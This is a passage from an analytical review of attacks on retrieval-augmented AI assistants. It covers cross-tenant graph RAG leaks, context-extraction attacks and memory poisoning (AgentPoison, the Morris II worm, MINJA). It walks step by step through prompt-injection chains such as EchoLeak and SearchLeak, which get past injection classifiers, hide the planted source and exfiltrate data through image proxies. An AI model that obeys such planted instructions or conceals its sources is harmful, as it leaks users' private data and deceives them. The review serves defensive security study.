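Even without an attacker, 334 of 350 ordinary questions on the artificial archive caused leaks. Thornton also tested four ways of planting 9 to 20 chunks to create more links. All four made every test question cause a leak, exposing about 20.5 unauthorised items per question, but questions written to mention shared entities already exposed 19.4 without planted text. A limit of 100 nodes on the graph step capped the total.

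Removing the obvious shared entities wouldn't fix the problem either. When Thornton varied the number of these entities from 0 to 40, the share of questions with a leak stayed between 93% and 95%, although the number of leaked items rose by 60%. Dates, sums of money and generic terms also link documents from different tenants. The steady share counts against Thornton's explanation that the three collections differ because they have different numbers of shared entities. The collections also differ in writing style, size and labelling.

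### What the check at every hop does

The remedy in the paper is to check each node that the graph step reaches:

$$\text{allow}(u,x)=(t_x=t_u)\ \text{and}\ (\ell_x\le\ell_u)$$

This check reduced the leakage to zero on all three collections and added less than a millisecond. However, the zero follows from the definitions, because the check removes every item with the wrong tenant or too high a sensitivity, and RPR counts exactly those items. Wrong labels are a harder test. Leakage stayed at zero when Thornton randomly changed up to 5% of the sensitivity labels, but that test left the tenant labels correct.

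On the artificial archive, the check removed 54 items per question, only 16 of them unauthorised. The others were presumably entity nodes, which always fail the check because they belong to no tenant. Thornton calls this functionally equivalent to turning off traversal through entities. In the experiment, however, the system followed all the links before applying the check, so permitted chunks that it had reached through an entity stayed in the context. A version that stopped at each node that failed the check would never get past an entity, so it would lose those chunks too.

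Thornton suggests labelling each entity with all the tenants whose documents mention it, letting users pass through entities their own tenant's documents mention, and checking permissions at the chunks. The paper doesn't test this design, which may have a gap. The system gives the model each entity's name, type and top three relations, and one of those relations may come from another tenant's document. For example, "Pump supplier: takeover target" could reveal a secret even if no chunk leaked. Thornton's metrics would miss this because they don't count entity nodes without a tenant. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that graph-based systems leak less raw text than ordinary RAG but more entities and relationships, which suggests that the gap matters.

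### Disturbing the first retrieved chunks

The seed chunks determine which part of the graph the system explores, so an attacker can also use them to hide evidence. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GraphRAG-LTM* with three levels of attacker access. At the lowest level, the attacker sees how the search ranks chunks and swaps up to five words in the question to lower the original seeds in the ranking. At the next level, the attacker has the retriever's internal parameters and can choose better swaps. At the highest level, the attacker also deletes 5% of the links in the graph built for that question, starting with those that connect different documents.

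With Llama 3 8B, the average F1 score for answers fell from 30.8 to 19.8, 14.7 and 13.9 at the three levels. The averages cover three retrievers and three sets of questions that need several documents to answer. On one of those sets, HotpotQA, Tang and colleagues also tested the word swaps and the deleted links separately, which shows whether the two interact. The table gives the F1 scores from these tests for retrieving the facts that support the answer.

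| Condition | Swaps chosen from rankings | Swaps chosen from the retriever's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| Word swaps only | 37.9 | 33.5 |
| Deleted links only | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Both | 31.3 | 31.8 |
| Drop beyond the sum of the separate drops | 5.3 | 0.4 |

The weaker swaps barely affect retrieval on their own, but they do more damage once links are missing. Tang and colleagues suggest that the graph normally recovers evidence after a small change in ranking, and that deleting links prevents this. The stronger swaps show almost no interaction with the missing links, perhaps because the graph could recover little evidence after them even with its links intact.

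The ranking-based swaps lowered answer quality even where retrieval hardly changed. The altered wording may have worsened the model's answers directly, so not all of the drop is evidence about the graph. The threat model is also limited, because an outside user who rewords a question spoils only their own answer. To harm someone else, an attacker would need to control that person's queries. Tang and colleagues measured lost evidence and worse answers, but did not test whether the attacks exposed documents.

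### Getting the context into the answer

A restricted chunk in the context doesn't always reach the user. Thornton tested three language models on leaked contexts, and the highest "entity contamination rate" in their answers was 0.32. An attacker can make the chunk more likely to reach the user by asking the model to repeat its context.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, compared six attacks that try to copy a collection through its question box. Each query has two parts. One steers the search towards chunks the attacker hasn't seen, and the other tells the model to reproduce the retrieved text. If the attacker sends N queries and each retrieves k chunks, at most k × N different chunks can leak. Coverage is the share of that maximum that the search retrieves. The trigger rate is the share of queries for which the model repeats at least one chunk closely enough. Their product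 roughly predicts the share that leaks:

$$\text{leaked share}\approx\text{coverage}\times\text{trigger rate}$$

These results are for 200 queries to the Enron collection:

| Attack | Model | Coverage | Trigger rate | Product | Leaked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoR | Gemini 3 Flash | 88.4% | 100% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| TGTB | Gemini 3 Flash | 87.4% | 88.5% | 77.3% | 72.3% |
| TGTB | Qwen3 235B | 87.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
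| DGEA | Gemini 3 Flash | 15.2% | 83.0% | 12.6% | 11.2% |

TGTB retrieves nearly the same share with both models, but Qwen rarely follows TGTB's instruction. DGEA's instruction usually works, but its queries keep retrieving the same chunks. An attack leaks little unless its queries retrieve new chunks and the model follows its instruction.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues conclude that the steering method and the instruction contribute independently. This is mostly right, but the system searches with the whole query, so the instruction can also affect retrieval. When they combined every steering method with every instruction on a collection of scientific papers, changing the instruction hardly affected coverage for most methods, but for one method coverage ranged from 18.5% to 48.1%.

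Models that scored higher on an instruction-following test also had higher trigger rates. The correlation was 0.58, which would account for about a third of the variation between models.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues then added a reranker, a rewriter and a summariser one at a time. The rewriter turns each question into several versions to widen the search, and the summariser extracts the relevant parts of each chunk. The figures below are averages of their results over six models and three collections. The faithfulness score measures how closely answers stick to the retrieved text.

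| Pipeline | Coverage | Leaked share | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 74% | 14.0% | 76 |
| With reranker | 73% | 12.3% | 71 |
| With reranker and rewriter | 79% | 11.8% | 64 |
| With reranker, rewriter and summariser | 79% | 5.0% | 49 |

The reranker makes little difference, since it mainly reorders chunks the search has already found. Zhang, Dong and colleagues warn that the rewriter makes attacks easier by improving poorly designed queries. The rewriter did raise average coverage, but coverage fell slightly on one of the three collections, and the average leaked share didn't rise.

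The summariser reduced leakage in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and collection, but faithfulness also fell in 16. The leakage figures may overstate its protection, because a chunk counts as leaked only if the answer reproduces more than about half of it, and summarising removes much of the wording. An answer could still reveal an account number without counting as a leak. *Exposing Privacy Risks* found that summarising reduced leakage when attackers collected whatever they could, but sometimes increased it when they sought particular details, because the summary kept or emphasised those details.

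### Where permission checks are enough

A permission check can keep restricted text from a user if the labels are correct and current, and if the check covers every route into the model's context, including vector search, the graph, cached results and saved summaries. Under those conditions, an employee who makes the model repeat its context learns only what they could have opened anyway.

Checking permission labels doesn't stop a customer from copying a commercial database. A publisher may want subscribers to get answers from any of its articles, but not to download all of them. Every chunk is permitted, so the attack can be detected only from the total retrieved. In a longer run of one attack, Zhang, Dong and colleagues reached 30% of a collection after 500 queries and 84% after 6,000. Limiting the number of queries would therefore slow this attack more than permission labels would.

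Permission to read a document also doesn't show that its contents are safe. Everyone at the heating company can read the public folder, so a document there passes the check even if it contains a false account number or an indirect prompt injection. The danger is greater when the reader has wide access. For example, when the finance manager asks about the payroll, the search might return a confidential payroll chunk along with a public chunk containing an instruction to put the figures into a link to an outside server. The manager has permission to read both, so the check correctly allows them. If the model follows the instruction, the fraudster may receive figures that a search with the fraudster's own permissions would not have returned.

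## Which chained attacks have worked against products in use?

In 2025, a security company demonstrated EchoLeak, an attack that let an outsider steal private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email. The email entered Copilot's prompt together with an employee's private documents. Copilot then put private data into the address of an image, and the employee's browser sent the data out when it requested the image. Security companies have also demonstrated related chains in Slack, Google's Gemini, another part of Copilot and a retailer's shopping assistant. There is no public evidence that criminals have used any of these attacks.

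### EchoLeak step by step

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack on behalf of Aim Labs, the research team that found it. Copilot answers employees' questions from their mailboxes, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send an employee an email. In its final form, the attack works like this:

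1. The attacker sends an employee a long email that looks like a collection of guides to office procedures. Instructions follow each heading. The email sits in the mailbox, where Copilot can search it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, for example about taking leave. Copilot retrieves part of the email along with genuine documents.
3. Microsoft runs a classifier that should keep prompt injections from reaching the model. It misses this one because the instructions read like a request to the human recipient.
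4. The model follows the instructions. It picks the most sensitive item in its context and adds it to a web address.
5. Copilot's answer includes an image with that address. A filter removes links to outside sites, but it doesn't recognise the less common notation that this image uses.
6. The browser loads the image automatically, through a Microsoft Teams service that the page's security rules permit. The service contacts the attacker's server, which records the address and the private data in it.

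The email also contains an instruction not to mention the email in the answer, so the employee sees no citation that points to the attacker. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack, the employee would see nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

Reddy and Gujral worked from public accounts and didn't reproduce the attack. They conclude that Microsoft's safeguards each failed under modest pressure. That fairly describes the individual bypasses, which needed no special equipment or access, but finding a set that worked together took longer. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that the Aim team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. Once someone has found such a chain, repeating it takes little more than sending an email.

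### RAG spraying

The attacker can't choose what the employee asks in step 2. In the mail experiment by Chang and colleagues, the attacker knew each question and wrote one email for it. Aim Labs instead used what Ravia calls "RAG spraying", in which the attacker spreads the malicious text over many subjects so that some part is likely to match whatever the employee asks.

Ravia explains that a short email has only one embedding, so it matches few questions. An attacker can cover more subjects by sending many emails, or one long email that the system cuts into chunks. Aim Labs chose the long email, presented its sections as complete guides to subjects such as employee onboarding, HR questions and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each section. The repetition matters because the search may return only one chunk, and a chunk without the instructions would have no effect.

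An invented example shows how much this could help. Suppose each section reaches the top k for 2% of an employee's questions, and no question retrieves two sections. If the email has s sections and the employee asks m unrelated questions, the probability that Copilot retrieves the email at least once is

$$P=1-(1-0.02\,s)^m$$

The attacker needs the email to be retrieved only once. Over ten questions, the chance of that is 18% for an email with one section and 89% for an email with ten. The real gain from adding sections would be smaller if they overlapped, or if the company's own documents ranked higher. Most companies have genuine documents about leave, and Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that planted passages do badly where the collection already answers the question well. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but he doesn't say how often.

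Aim Labs also considered a method that relies more directly on embeddings. Small random changes to the spelling of a text leave it readable to a language model but can change its embedding substantially. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the cosine similarity between a text and its altered version fell as low as 0.7, which was lower than the similarity between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. An attacker could therefore plant many altered copies of the same instructions, each with a different embedding. Aim Labs didn't use this method because it didn't know which embedding model Copilot used.

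Altered copies might also have worked less well than Ravia suggests. He describes even, dense coverage of the embedding space as ideal, but employees' questions cluster around certain subjects, and a chunk far from all of them won't rank high enough to be retrieved. Ordinary headings put the chunks close to questions employees are likely to ask.

EchoLeak may not have exploited a similarity search. Ravia assumes a vector database to simplify the explanation and says that Copilot might or might not use one. Headings that name common subjects would also match a keyword search. The demonstration shows that an attacker can write an email that matches many questions without seeing the search engine, but it doesn't show a specific weakness in embeddings.

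Two classifications of EchoLeak also omit vector weaknesses, although the attack would fail if the search never returned the email. Ravia lists three OWASP categories and considers prompt injection the best fit. Reddy and Gujral assign the attack's steps to five categories from OWASP's 2023 list, which had no category for vectors and embeddings.

### Getting the data out through an image

In Aim Labs' first method for extracting private data, Copilot's answer contained a link with the data in its address, and the victim had to click it. The researchers then replaced the link with an image, because browsers load images without a click.

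The browser then blocked the request. Copilot's web page has a Content Security Policy, whose rules include a list of domains from which the browser may load images. The attacker's domain wasn't on the list, but many Microsoft domains were, so Aim Labs looked for a service on one of them that would fetch an outside address on request. A SharePoint service did so, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. The researchers then found the Teams service, which required no invitation.

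The Teams service was working as designed. Teams uses it to fetch and cache outside images for link previews, according to a Microsoft employee cited in SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The browser contacted only Microsoft's servers, which the Content Security Policy permitted. The policy controls which servers the browser contacts, but not what those servers do next. Reddy and Gujral classify this step as server-side request forgery, a long-established web flaw in which an attacker causes someone else's server to send a request.

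A web address can hold only a limited amount of text, so it is better suited to leaking a password, a code or a few sentences than a whole file. That may be why the instructions asked for the most sensitive item instead of everything.

### What the victim had to do, and what was in reach

Aim Labs calls EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to click a link or open an attachment. The victim still has to ask Copilot a question, because in Ravia's account the attacker's email has no effect until Copilot retrieves it in response to one. In Aim's video, as SC Media describes it, the victim asks about a subject that appears in the email. Goldman's article says that Copilot scans emails in the background, which could give the impression that the email works without a question.

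The attack could also reach less data than some descriptions suggest. Ravia says it could leak anything in the model's context, which includes the conversation so far, the documents that Copilot has retrieved, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. That is much less than everything the employee can open. If the employee asks about leave, most of the retrieved documents will probably be about leave. The earlier conversation might contain something more valuable, but the attacker can't see it in advance.

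Permission checks couldn't stop this attack, just as they couldn't with the finance manager's payroll question. Ravia calls the problem an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source causes the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot was another confused deputy because it used the employee's access on behalf of the person who sent the email.

### When Microsoft fixed it

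Accounts differ on when Microsoft fixed the flaw. Reddy and Gujral, citing Aim Labs, date the full fix to May 2025, but Ravia says only that organisations were probably at risk until recently. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that the team found the flaw in January. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, discovered further problems in May, and needed five months in total. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June and said it had fully addressed the issue.

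The accounts agree that Microsoft repaired the flaw in stages and finished sometime between May and 11 June. The dates in EchoLeak's entry in the public vulnerability catalogue are consistent with this. According to Genevois Informatique's copy of the entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft reserved the catalogue number on 9 April and published the details on 11 June, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything.

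Microsoft said in its advisory that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence of attacks on customers. Microsoft was in a good position to check because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service, but in its statement to reporters it didn't explain how it had checked. Victims probably wouldn't have noticed an attack, since the answer didn't cite the email. The evidence therefore supports "no known exploitation", which is a slightly weaker claim than that no exploitation took place.

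Sources disagree on whether EchoLeak was the first attack of its type. Reddy and Gujral write that prompt injection was largely theoretical before it. The programmer Simon Willison calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and an example of what he calls the "lethal trifecta". The earlier attacks he describes needed someone to click a link. EchoLeak may have been the first attack on a widely used product that didn't need a click, but researchers had already extracted private data from a commercial assistant in 2024.

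### Slack AI

Slack AI is an assistant that answers questions from the messages in a company's Slack workspace. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attacker who already has an account in the workspace. The attacker creates a public channel that nobody else joins and posts instructions in it. The victim has saved an API key, a secret code that lets one program use another, in a private channel.

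When the victim asks Slack AI for the key, the search returns both the private message and the attacker's message. The answer looks like an error message with a link to log in again. The link's address contains the key, so clicking the link sends the key to the attacker.

The planted message opened with the name of the key, which the victim would probably use when asking for it. This resembles PoisonedRAG, which copies the question to the front of the passage, but here the attacker only has to predict a name. Willison (2024) describes Slack AI as "RAG-style" search. Neither he nor PromptArmor says whether the search compares embeddings or matches keywords, but text that contains the exact name should rank high either way.

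PromptArmor found that the attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of ordinary search results, even though it had reached the model. Slack AI's answer also cited only the private message, so an employee who checked the citation would have found only their own note. But in a variant that showed the victim a phishing link without stealing any data, the answer did cite the attacker's channel.

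Slack initially told PromptArmor that the evidence was insufficient, because every member of a workspace can read public channels by design. Slack was right about permissions but missed that the model followed instructions in one permitted message while reading another. Slack later patched the flaw, according to Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels*.

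The demonstrated attack needed an account in the workspace, which limited it to insiders and people who had broken into an insider's account. On 14 August 2024, the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI also began to use uploaded files in its answers. PromptArmor warned that an outsider could now send an employee a PDF with hidden instructions and wait for the employee to upload it. That attack was plausible, but PromptArmor had finished its tests before the change and didn't try it.

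### A calendar invitation to Gemini

In EchoLeak and the Slack attack, the private data left in a web address. Miggo Security found that data could also leave Google's assistant, Gemini, through a calendar event, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in January. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. Nothing happens until the victim asks Gemini about their schedule, for example whether they have any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then reads the invitation along with the victim's other events and follows the instructions. It summarises the victim's meetings for a day, puts the summary in the description of a new event and gives the victim a harmless answer.

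Many companies' calendar settings let the attacker see the new event and read the summary. The attack depends on these settings, but it doesn't need a link, an image or a server of the attacker's own, so a filter that looks for suspicious web addresses would find nothing. The Hacker News also quotes the security company Praetorian, which had studied a different kind of assistant, as saying that any field, log or file a model can write to may become a way to get data out.

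According to TechBriefly (2026), Google uses a separate model to check for malicious instructions, but it missed the ones in the invitation because they looked safe. People often ask an assistant to summarise their meetings or create an event, so a classifier that sees only the wording is unlikely to flag such requests. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier in a similar way, with text that might have been an ordinary request to a colleague. In both cases, the evidence of malice was that an outsider had written the request, which the wording alone doesn't reveal.

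This attack probably didn't depend on similarity search. Android Authority reports that Gemini scans all calendar events when it answers a question about the user's availability. If so, the attacker only has to get an invitation into the calendar, and it doesn't have to resemble the question or outrank other events. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it.

### SearchLeak

A year after the EchoLeak disclosure, researchers found another way to send data out of Copilot through an image. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a chain of three weaknesses in Copilot Enterprise Search, which finds emails, meetings and files. The attacker sends the victim a link to Microsoft's own website with a prompt in the address, so there is no need to plant a document. When the victim clicks the link, the search page opens and Copilot carries out the prompt as if the victim had typed it.

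This is a direct prompt injection, although the person who submits the query didn't write it. It gives the attacker more control than EchoLeak did, because a SearchLeak prompt could tell Copilot what to search for, while an EchoLeak email could take only what happened to be in the context. In the demonstration, Copilot found an email and put its title into the address of an image. Titles can be valuable because some services put login codes in them. Varonis says that salary information, acquisition plans and other files were also within reach because Copilot searches with the user's full permissions, but the published example took only the title.

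The next weakness was the timing of a safeguard. Microsoft converted Copilot's answers into plain text so that the browser wouldn't load images from them, but only after Copilot had finished writing. Browsers display an answer as it arrives, so the browser requested the image before the conversion happened. A test that inspected only the finished answer would have missed the problem.

The image request still had to satisfy the Content Security Policy, which permitted requests to Microsoft's Bing. Bing can fetch an image from a given address to search for similar ones. The attacker used that feature to make Bing's servers contact the attacker's server at an address containing the email title.

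Bing filled the role that Teams had in EchoLeak, and it was already on the list of permitted image domains that Ravia published in 2025. This suggests that someone who had read the EchoLeak disclosure could have searched the rest of the list for services that fetch outside addresses. It doesn't prove that Microsoft left a known gap open, because the two attacks used different Copilot pages, which may have had separate policies. Fixes to other products have had similar problems. According to aggregoctt's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a reposted news article, the security company Radware bypassed OpenAI's fix for a ChatGPT flaw with a revised attack named ZombieAgent.

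Varonis says each of the three weaknesses was necessary. Without the prompt in the link, the attacker couldn't have put an image into the answer. If the safeguard had acted in time, the browser wouldn't have requested the image, and without Bing, the request would have been blocked. Fixing any one weakness would have stopped this version of the attack, but the attacker could then have looked for a replacement, as Aim Labs did when it moved from SharePoint to Teams.

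Microsoft applied its fix in early June 2026, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*, and Varonis published its report on 15 June. ThreatCluster, which collects security news, reports no observed exploitation. It lists Microsoft's severity score as 6.5, well below EchoLeak's 9.3, although Microsoft labelled both flaws critical. The difference is probably due in part to the click this attack needs, because the scoring system gives lower scores to attacks that require user interaction.

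### The retailer's shopping assistant

SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* summarises Rein Security's report on a large retailer's public shopping assistant. Rein hasn't named the retailer, for legal reasons. When the assistant compares products, it can retrieve content from outside websites. Rein's researchers used this feature to make it retrieve a page they controlled, which contained instructions.

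They then found that a classifier restricted the app's main chat to shopping, but the ordinary search field didn't have the same restriction. The researchers used that field to obtain parts of the assistant's internal prompt and information about its tools. They say they used this information to run their own code in the systems behind the assistant. The report lists a fifth stage, in which the researchers decrypted the app's network traffic and found Google Maps keys in it.

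It is unclear how much of this is a chain. Knowing the assistant's tools would help an attacker misuse them, so the third stage plausibly led to the fourth. But the keys look like a separate finding, because anyone who can decrypt an app's traffic on their own device can read the keys in it, whether or not the assistant has flaws.

The claim about running code is the most serious in the report and has the least public support. Nobody outside Rein appears to have confirmed it, and outsiders can't check it while the retailer remains anonymous. Rein says it changed no production systems and saw no user data outside its own test session. The attacker uses the assistant directly, so the main danger is to the retailer's systems, not to another user's documents as in the other four cases.

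Rein reported the problems on 13 March 2026 and says the retailer hadn't fixed them by 16 July. The assistant used a large cloud provider's search service for RAG. It's unclear from the published account whether that service retrieved the malicious page by similarity, so the role of the vector layer is unknown.

### Did the vector layer matter?

| | EchoLeak | Slack AI | Gemini calendar | SearchLeak | Retailer's assistant |
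|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Email from an outsider | Message in a public channel, from a workspace member | Calendar invitation | Prompt inside a link to Microsoft's site | Outside web page, then the app's search field |
| How the content was fetched | Copilot's search, after a question on a matching subject | Slack AI's search, after a question about the key | Gemini read the calendar's events | No retrieval; the link supplied the query | Product comparison feature |
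| What the injection did | Put a sensitive item into an image address | Put the key into a link | Copied a summary of meetings into a new event | Searched the mailbox and put an email title into an image address | Revealed prompt and tool details; reportedly ran code |
| Data in reach | Anything in Copilot's context | Private messages that the search returned | The victim's meetings | Anything the victim could search | Prompt and tool details; possibly the retailer's systems |
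| Exit | Image request through Teams | Link to the attacker's site | Event visible to the attacker | Image request through Bing | Not described in detail |
| User action | Ask Copilot a question | Ask a question, then click | Ask about the schedule | Click a link | None; the attacker uses the app |
| Fix | Complete by 11 June 2025 | Patched after the report | Fixed by January 2026 | Early June 2026 | None by 16 July 2026 |
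| Similarity search | Ranking mattered; use of embeddings unconfirmed | Ranking mattered; use of embeddings unknown | Incidental | Incidental to entry; method of finding data unknown | Unknown |

Only EchoLeak and the Slack attack clearly depended on getting planted text to rank. In both, the researchers used ordinary words that a user might include in a question. None of the five attacks used optimised trigger fragments, stolen embeddings or inversion. This doesn't show that those techniques would fail against products. The researchers had little reason to try them because simpler methods worked, and they usually didn't know which embedding model the product used.

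Researchers may also have found few vector attacks because they were looking for other kinds. A leak through a link or an image is easy to demonstrate in a video, and a software company can confirm it quickly. A planted passage that makes an assistant give slightly wrong answers is harder to report as a security flaw, even if it does more harm.

A better search engine would have done little to stop the Gemini attack, which was delivered through the calendar, or SearchLeak, which supplied its own query. In EchoLeak and the Slack attack, a system could have kept the planted text out of the prompt by taking account of who wrote it. Ranking by relevance helped the attackers because the email and the Slack message were both written to look relevant.

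### Demonstrations and real thefts

AI incident databases don't always make clear whether anyone suffered a loss. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, describes the attack as "directly causing harm" through data theft, but Varonis had demonstrated only that the theft was possible, and ThreatCluster reports no known victims. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* more accurately labels the Slack case an "exercise". Both entries describe researchers' tests, so including them in a count of successful attacks would inflate it.

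The companies that found these flaws also sell security products or services, and some of their reports advertise them. Ravia, for example, ends by recommending Aim's guardrails. The companies therefore have a reason to emphasise the worst outcome, such as the theft of salary files when the demonstration took an email title. There is less reason to doubt that the attacks worked, since Microsoft, Google and Slack all repaired their products after receiving the reports. For the retailer's case, however, the only evidence is still Rein's account.

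The reports give much less information about how often the attacks would succeed. Ravia, PromptArmor and Varonis each show a working example but give no success rate. The researchers could also prepare the accounts and choose the questions, whereas a criminal would have to send the email without knowing what the employee will ask or which documents Copilot will retrieve along with the email. But a criminal could send it to thousands of employees and would profit even if only a few asked a suitable question.

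## What changes when the system stores or acts on a compromised answer?

Deleting a planted document ends an attack only if the attacker's claim or instructions aren't stored anywhere else. Assistants that save summaries, remember past tasks or write emails make copies that a later search can return. Assistants with tools can also change things outside the conversation, and deleting text doesn't reverse those changes.

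### How an answer becomes a source

In the refund fraud at the heating company, the false account number survived in the ticket archive after administrators had deleted the PDF. It got there in a loop:

1. A clerk asks where a refund should go. The search returns the planted chunk, and the assistant gives the fraudster's account number.
2. The assistant saves a summary of the exchange as a resolved ticket.
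3. The system embeds the ticket like any other document.
4. Another clerk asks a similar question. The search returns the ticket, and the assistant repeats the number and saves another summary.

The ticket may work better for the fraudster than the PDF did. Like a PoisonedRAG passage, it contains the question, so it should rank high when the next clerk asks the same thing. It also comes from the company's own system, and a scan for hidden instructions would miss it because it contains only a false fact.

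Suppose clerks ask about refunds n times a week. The search returns a contaminated text with probability r, the assistant then repeats the number with probability a, and it saves the answer with probability s. The expected number of new copies per week is

$$C=n\,r\,a\,s$$

With n = 10, r = 0.9, a = 0.6 and s = 1, C is 5.4. If administrators delete the PDF after a week, they remove one source and leave about five.

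### AgentPoison and Morris II

The first studies of this problem appeared in 2024. Many agents (assistants that plan steps and use tools) store past tasks with their solutions and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for a new task. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted a few false examples containing a trigger phrase in this kind of memory. If a user's request contains the same phrase, the agent is meant to retrieve those examples and copy their action, such as a sudden stop by a self-driving car. The attacker needs to write to the memory and get the trigger phrase into the victim's request.

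The attack depends entirely on similarity search. The attacker chooses x to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n}\sum_{j}\big\|E(q_j\oplus x)-c_n\big\|\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{|Q|}\sum_j\big\|E(q_j\oplus x)-\bar E(x)\big\|$$

Here $q_j$ is one of |Q| ordinary requests, the N points $c_n$ are the centres of clusters of ordinary embeddings, and $\bar E(x)$ is the average embedding of the requests with the trigger. The left term pushes requests with the trigger away from ordinary ones, and the right term pulls requests with the trigger closer to each other. They end up in their own region, where their nearest neighbours are the planted examples. Further constraints keep the trigger readable and the harmful action likely.

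Chen and colleagues planted 20 examples among 23,000 in a driving agent, 4 among 10,000 in a question-answering agent, and 2 among 700 in a medical-records agent. On average, the agent retrieved only planted examples in 81% of tests, and the intended harm followed in 63% of tests. The abstract gives an attack success rate of over 80%, which matches the retrieval figure rather than the harm figure.

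Even 63% may overstate the attack's effect. In one set-up with Llama 3, the medical agent took the attacker's action in only 8% of the cases where it had retrieved the planted examples, yet the recorded harm rate was 69%. The same agent failed 67% of tasks when it wasn't under attack, so some of the recorded harm was probably ordinary failure. The main results don't include a harm rate without an attack.

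Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, assumed an attacker who can only send an email. They called their attack Morris II after the internet worm of 1988. The email combines ordinary text with a jailbreak j, which gets the model to accept what follows, an instruction r to copy the prompt into the output, and a malicious instruction m. If the attack works, the model G turns this email into a new one with the same parts, plus private data p:

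$$G(\text{pre}_1\,\|\,j\,\|\,r\,\|\,m\,\|\,\text{suf}_1)\rightarrow \text{pre}_2\,\|\,j\,\|\,r\,\|\,m\,\|\,p\,\|\,\text{suf}_2$$

The recipient's assistant stores the new email, retrieves it when writing another, and infects the next recipient. The private data goes to whoever the victim was writing to, not to the attacker, so Cohen and colleagues describe the purpose as embarrassing the victims.

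The researchers built their own email assistant and gave it 20 Enron employees' mailboxes, each containing 100 emails and the worm. With Gemini 1.5 Flash and 20 emails in the context, retrieval, copying and data theft all succeeded for about 20% of replies and expanded drafts. The rate was lower for emails the assistant wrote from a subject line alone. Those subject lines didn't mention Enron, while the worm opened with a paragraph about the company.

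Twenty emails were about a fifth of each mailbox, so choosing them at random would also have included the worm about 20% of the time. In a separate test, the system retrieved 60% of the mailbox, and the worm was among those emails 57% of the time with Google's embedding model and 35% with another. Both rates are below the 60% expected by chance. The study shows that the prompt can copy itself once a model reads it, but it is poor evidence that the worm would rank high in a mailbox of 20,000 messages. An attacker might raise the worm's rank with a trigger fragment like those of Chang and colleagues.

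When Cohen and colleagues put the worm into the context every time, it both copied itself and stole data more than 90% of the time until the eleventh hop from one assistant to the next. By the twentieth hop, the rate was 40–80%. The worm keeps spreading only if each infected assistant infects, on average, more than one other before someone cleans it. That would take more than five emails to uninfected users at a success rate of 20%, and more than a hundred at 1%.

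Cohen and colleagues ran all their experiments in a laboratory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that their "zero-click" worm still needs an application that indexes and retrieves emails automatically. More recent worms use other routes. *AgentWorm* (2026) claims the first fully autonomous self-replicating attack in a production-scale agent ecosystem, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spreads between agent frameworks through files the agents keep. If an agent loads such a file in every session, the worm doesn't need to rank in search results.

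### Poisoning memory with ordinary questions

AgentPoison's attacker needs write access to the memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that an ordinary user can carry out just by asking questions. MINJA requires a memory that all users share, as the staff of a hospital might.

Suppose an attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's records. The agent stores each question with the reasoning it used to answer, and retrieves the most similar past questions as examples. The attacker asks about A and adds a claim that A's data has moved to B's file. The agent writes this claim into its reasoning as a "bridging step", looks up B and stores the exchange. The attacker then asks more questions about A, shortening the added claim each time. The agent keeps writing the bridging step because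 it retrieves its own earlier answers as examples. Eventually the claim is gone from the question, and the memory holds an ordinary question about A with reasoning that leads to B's records. A doctor's question about A will closely resemble the stored one, so the agent is likely to retrieve it as an example and may look up B instead.

Dong and colleagues tested three kinds of agent, mostly with 15 attack questions for each pair of patients, drugs or products. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions produced a malicious record, and the agents then answered 76.8% of victims' questions with the attacker's reasoning. Retrieval used embeddings, and the attack worked with all six embedding models they tried on the medical agent.

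They also varied the number of harmless questions from other users. The attack success rates were:

| Data | 25 harmless questions | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, hospital records | 68.9% | 61.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
| eICU, intensive-care records | 95.6% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% |
| Webshop, online shopping | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.8% |

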